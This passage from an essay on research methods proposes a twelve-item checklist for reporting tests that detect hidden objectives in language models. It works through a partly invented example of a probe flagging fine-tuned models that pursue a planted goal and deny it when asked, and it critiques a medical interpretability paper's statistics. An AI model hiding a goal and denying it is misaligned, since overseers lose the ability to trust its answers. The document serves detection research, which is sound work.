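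*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a public database of results from AI evaluations in general, which shows readers what details are missing. Of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5 percent lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the evaluation, and no benchmark had a link to a preregistered plan. The median benchmark had only three of the 28 fields filled in (10.7 percent). That figure is low partly because of the database itself, which takes many of the fields from automatically generated descriptions and had these for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Showing the gaps is still a good idea to borrow, so researchers who tested no controls should write "none" instead of deleting the row.

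*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* presents a workflow for interpretability findings of every kind. Researchers state what they want to explain, which kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure error. They then report how well the best explanation fits, whether other explanations fit equally well, how much the result varies with the data and analysis choices, how it compares with null models, and what kind of claim they are making. A detection test also needs separate counts of misses and false alarms, which the workflow doesn't include.

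A reporting checklist cannot guarantee a good study. The EQUATOR Network warns against using reporting guidelines to judge a study's design, and Lan and colleagues note that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

### Twelve items and the reasons for them

Most of these items have a counterpart in STARD. The main additions are held-out cases, clustering and null models.

1. Target condition and unit. A detection rate for "was trained on risky advice" is not a rate for "is misaligned", and a rate per transcript is not a rate per model.
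2. Intended use. A test that selects models for a longer audit can have more false alarms than one that blocks a release. If researchers state the use in advance, they can't pick one later to suit the results.
3. Origin of positives and negatives. Bossuyt and colleagues warn that a medical test's measured accuracy may not hold in practice if all the controls were healthy. Models that nobody has fine-tuned are similarly easy controls.
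4. Label checks. Readers need to know what evidence supports each label, and whether the people who checked it knew the test's verdict. Someone who knows that the test flagged a control may search it harder for a hidden objective.
5. Cases used for tuning and cases held out. Error rates usually look too good on cases that researchers used to choose the layer or the prompts.
6. Threshold rule and the date of freezing. Researchers who set the threshold after seeing the scores can get almost any false-alarm rate they like on those cases.
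7. Raw counts. With all four cells of the two-by-two table, readers can calculate any measure they prefer, including ones that the authors left out.
8. Intervals that respect clustering. Twenty models with ten objectives usually provide less information than twenty models with twenty objectives.
9. Results by stratum. STARD includes the severity of disease among patients who have it and the other diagnoses among those who don't. For planted models, the equivalents are the training method and how often the behaviour appears. For negatives, it is the kind of control.
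10. Null-model results. These show whether the same analysis would also "find" the structure in a network that has learned nothing.
11. Cases excluded. Dropping weak cases raises sensitivity, so the report should give the number dropped, the reason and the test's verdicts on them.
12. Range of use supported. Readers should be able to see whether their own model resembles the ones in the study.

### The completed report

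The test in this example is a probe that reads one layer of a model while the model answers 500 fixed prompts. The model's score is the average over the prompts. The counts of 17 out of 20 and 1 out of 20 come from the running example, and the other details are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Target condition and unit | A hidden objective, meaning a goal that the model pursues in ordinary tasks and denies when asked. One verdict per model. |
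| 2. Intended use | Choosing which fine-tuned models get a longer manual audit. We do not propose the test for approving releases. |
| 3. Positives and negatives | All models come from one open-weight base model. Positives: 10 objectives, each planted once with transcripts and once with synthetic documents. Negatives: 10 matched models with the same training on harmless data, and 10 ordinary fine-tuned models from other developers. |
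| 4. Label checks | All 20 planted models pursued their objective on at least half of 100 prompts written to reveal it. In unfamiliar tasks, 16 still did. The test flagged 15 of these 16 and 2 of the other 4. Auditors who did not know the verdicts spent two hours on each control and found no hidden objective. |
| 5. Tuning and held-out cases | We trained the probe and chose its layer on 40 other models. None of their objectives appears in the test set. |
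| 6. Threshold | The highest score among 30 further controls, which keeps the false-alarm rate on similar models below 9.5 percent with 95 percent confidence. We froze the test on 2 March and scored the test set on 9 March. |
| 7. Raw counts | Planted: 17 flagged, 3 not flagged. Controls: 1 flagged, 19 not flagged. |
| 8. Intervals (95%) | Sensitivity 85 percent (53 to 97), allowing for 10 clusters of two models with an estimated intraclass correlation of 0.64. Specificity 95 percent (75 to 99.9), treating the controls as independent. |
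| 9. Strata | Flagged, by training method: transcripts 8/10, documents 9/10. By how often the objective affects ordinary answers: at least 5 in 100, 12/12; less often, 5/8. False alarms: matched models 1/10, ordinary models 0/10. |
| 10. Null models | The test flagged 0 of 20 networks with random weights. We also retrained the probe 199 times on shuffled labels, and no version got as many as 36 of the 40 verdicts right (p = 0.005). |
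| 11. Exclusions | We excluded 4 planted models, with 2 further objectives, because they failed the first label check. The test flagged 1 of them. Including them, it flagged 18 of 24. |
| 12. Range supported | Planted objectives that affect at least 1 in 100 ordinary answers, in models fine-tuned from this base model by either method. Not tested: natural objectives, other base models, reinforcement learning, or models that try to evade the test. |

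Unlike the two percentages, the table shows that all three misses involve objectives that rarely affect the model's answers. Two of them may not be misses, because those models stopped pursuing their objective in unfamiliar tasks.

The clustering also weakens the evidence that the test provides about a new model. At the lower ends of both intervals, a flag multiplies the odds of a hidden objective by 2.1 and a clean result multiplies them by 0.63. If all 20 planted models were independent, these factors would be 2.5 and 0.5.

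### Three ways to summarise it

Most readers will see only a sentence or two about the study. This one is too strong:

> The test detects hidden objectives in language models with 85 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity.

Both numbers are correct, but a reader would reasonably apply them to any language model, including one whose objective nobody planted. This one is too vague:

> The test shows promise for finding some hidden objectives, although further validation is needed.

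That would be equally true if the test had flagged 11 of the 20 planted models. A good summary gives the counts and says what kind of models they describe:

> With a threshold fixed in advance, the test flagged 17 of 20 models with planted objectives (85 percent; 95 percent interval, 53 to 97) and 1 of 20 controls (5 percent; 95 percent interval, 0.1 to 25). All of them were based on the same model. We did not test it on natural objectives.

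### A published study that gives its counts

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied whether interpretability methods could correct a language model that misses medical emergencies and other hazards. They gave two models 400 patient cases, 144 of which physicians had judged to contain a hazard. A physician wrote half of the cases for the study, and the other half were real patient messages. An answer counted as detecting a hazard if it contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor".

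The sensitivity and specificity in the paper describe the models' answers, not an interpretability test, but the format is a good one. These are the results for one of the models, Qwen 2.5 7B, before any correction:

| Cases | Hazards flagged | Harmless cases flagged | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a physician | 62/132 | 22/68 | 47% (39–56) | 68% (56–78) |
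| Real messages | 3/12 | 18/188 | 25% (7–59) | 90% (86–94) |
| All | 65/144 | 40/256 | 45% (37–53) | 84% (80–88) |

Basu and colleagues also trained probes to recognise hazards from Qwen's activations. The probe on the best of 28 layers had an AUROC of 0.982, and they describe a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its actions. They got that figure by subtracting a sensitivity of 45 percent from an AUROC of 98 percent, which are different measures. The counts allow a fairer comparison, using accuracy for both. Qwen answered 281 of 400 cases correctly, or 70 percent, and the probe's accuracy was 96 percent, so the gap is 26 points.

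The separate rows also show that most of the hazards are in the physician's cases and most of the harmless cases are real messages. A probe that could only tell the two halves apart, and called all of the physician's cases hazards, would be right on 320 of the 400 cases, or 80 percent. The paper doesn't give the probe's results for each half, so readers can't tell how much this difference helped it. The AUROC was already 0.964 at the first layer, which suggests that the probe could achieve most of its performance from the wording alone. A comparison with a random-weight network would have tested this.

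The attempts at correction had limited success. Changing SAE features linked to hazards didn't correct any of Qwen's misses. The best method, which pushed Qwen's activations towards those seen when it detected a hazard, corrected 19 of 79 misses but lost 4 of 65 correct detections, which would raise sensitivity from 45 to 56 percent. However, the paper doesn't report how many harmless cases Qwen then flagged, so the method may simply have made it flag more cases of both kinds. Reading Qwen's original answers with a broader rule raised sensitivity more, to 73 percent.

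Readers can also check the intervals, which they couldn't do without the counts. The other model flagged 47 of the physician's 132 hazards. For those counts, the formula in the paper gives an interval of 28 to 44 percent, but the paper's table lists 26 to 46 percent. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion.

### When there are three or fewer known cases

Early work needs a shorter format. As a precedent from medicine, Vasey (2022) describes a guideline for small, early studies of AI systems that help doctors make decisions. *The Dead Salmons* likewise exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses rather than test them.

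With three or fewer known cases, a paper should give counts and no percentages, because "100 percent sensitivity" sounds like a measured rate even when it means two out of two. It should also avoid words such as "reliable" and "accurate". What remains is the target condition, the origin of the cases, the counts, the number of things the researchers tried, and what they didn't test. For an invented study, that fits in one paragraph:

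> We used a probe to look for hidden objectives in two models that we had trained to have one, and in one control. The probe flagged one of the two trained models and did not flag the control. We tried the probe at four layers and report the results from one, which we chose after seeing all four. At the other three, it flagged neither of the models trained to have a hidden objective. We have not tried the probe on any other models, so we do not know how often it would miss an objective or raise a false alarm.

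The number of layers is the easiest part to leave out and probably the most important.

### Whether full reporting costs too much

Twelve items are a lot for a small team to report, and long checklists can discourage people from using them. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* lists the length of STARD-AI as a possible barrier to its use.

Writing the items down is the easy part, because researchers already know how they chose their threshold and which cases they dropped. In the *European Radiology* study, checking a finished paper against 29 STARD items took a median of 19.5 minutes. The two-by-two table takes even less effort, yet 24 of 27 papers in *Radiology* left it out when the checklist was mandatory, so effort can't be the main reason for omissions.

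The completed example uses 114 models, not counting the random networks, and many teams couldn't train or collect that many. Some of the checks take much less work. *The Dead Salmons* points out that several kinds of null model need no retraining and at most one pass through the network, and that researchers can estimate uncertainty by resampling activations they have already saved.

When an item in the report would take a lot of work, researchers can make a narrower claim instead. A team with one base model can limit its conclusion to that model. A team with no controls can write "none" in the controls row and make no claim about false alarms. A report with these limits would be a poor basis for a release decision, but it could still make a useful paper.
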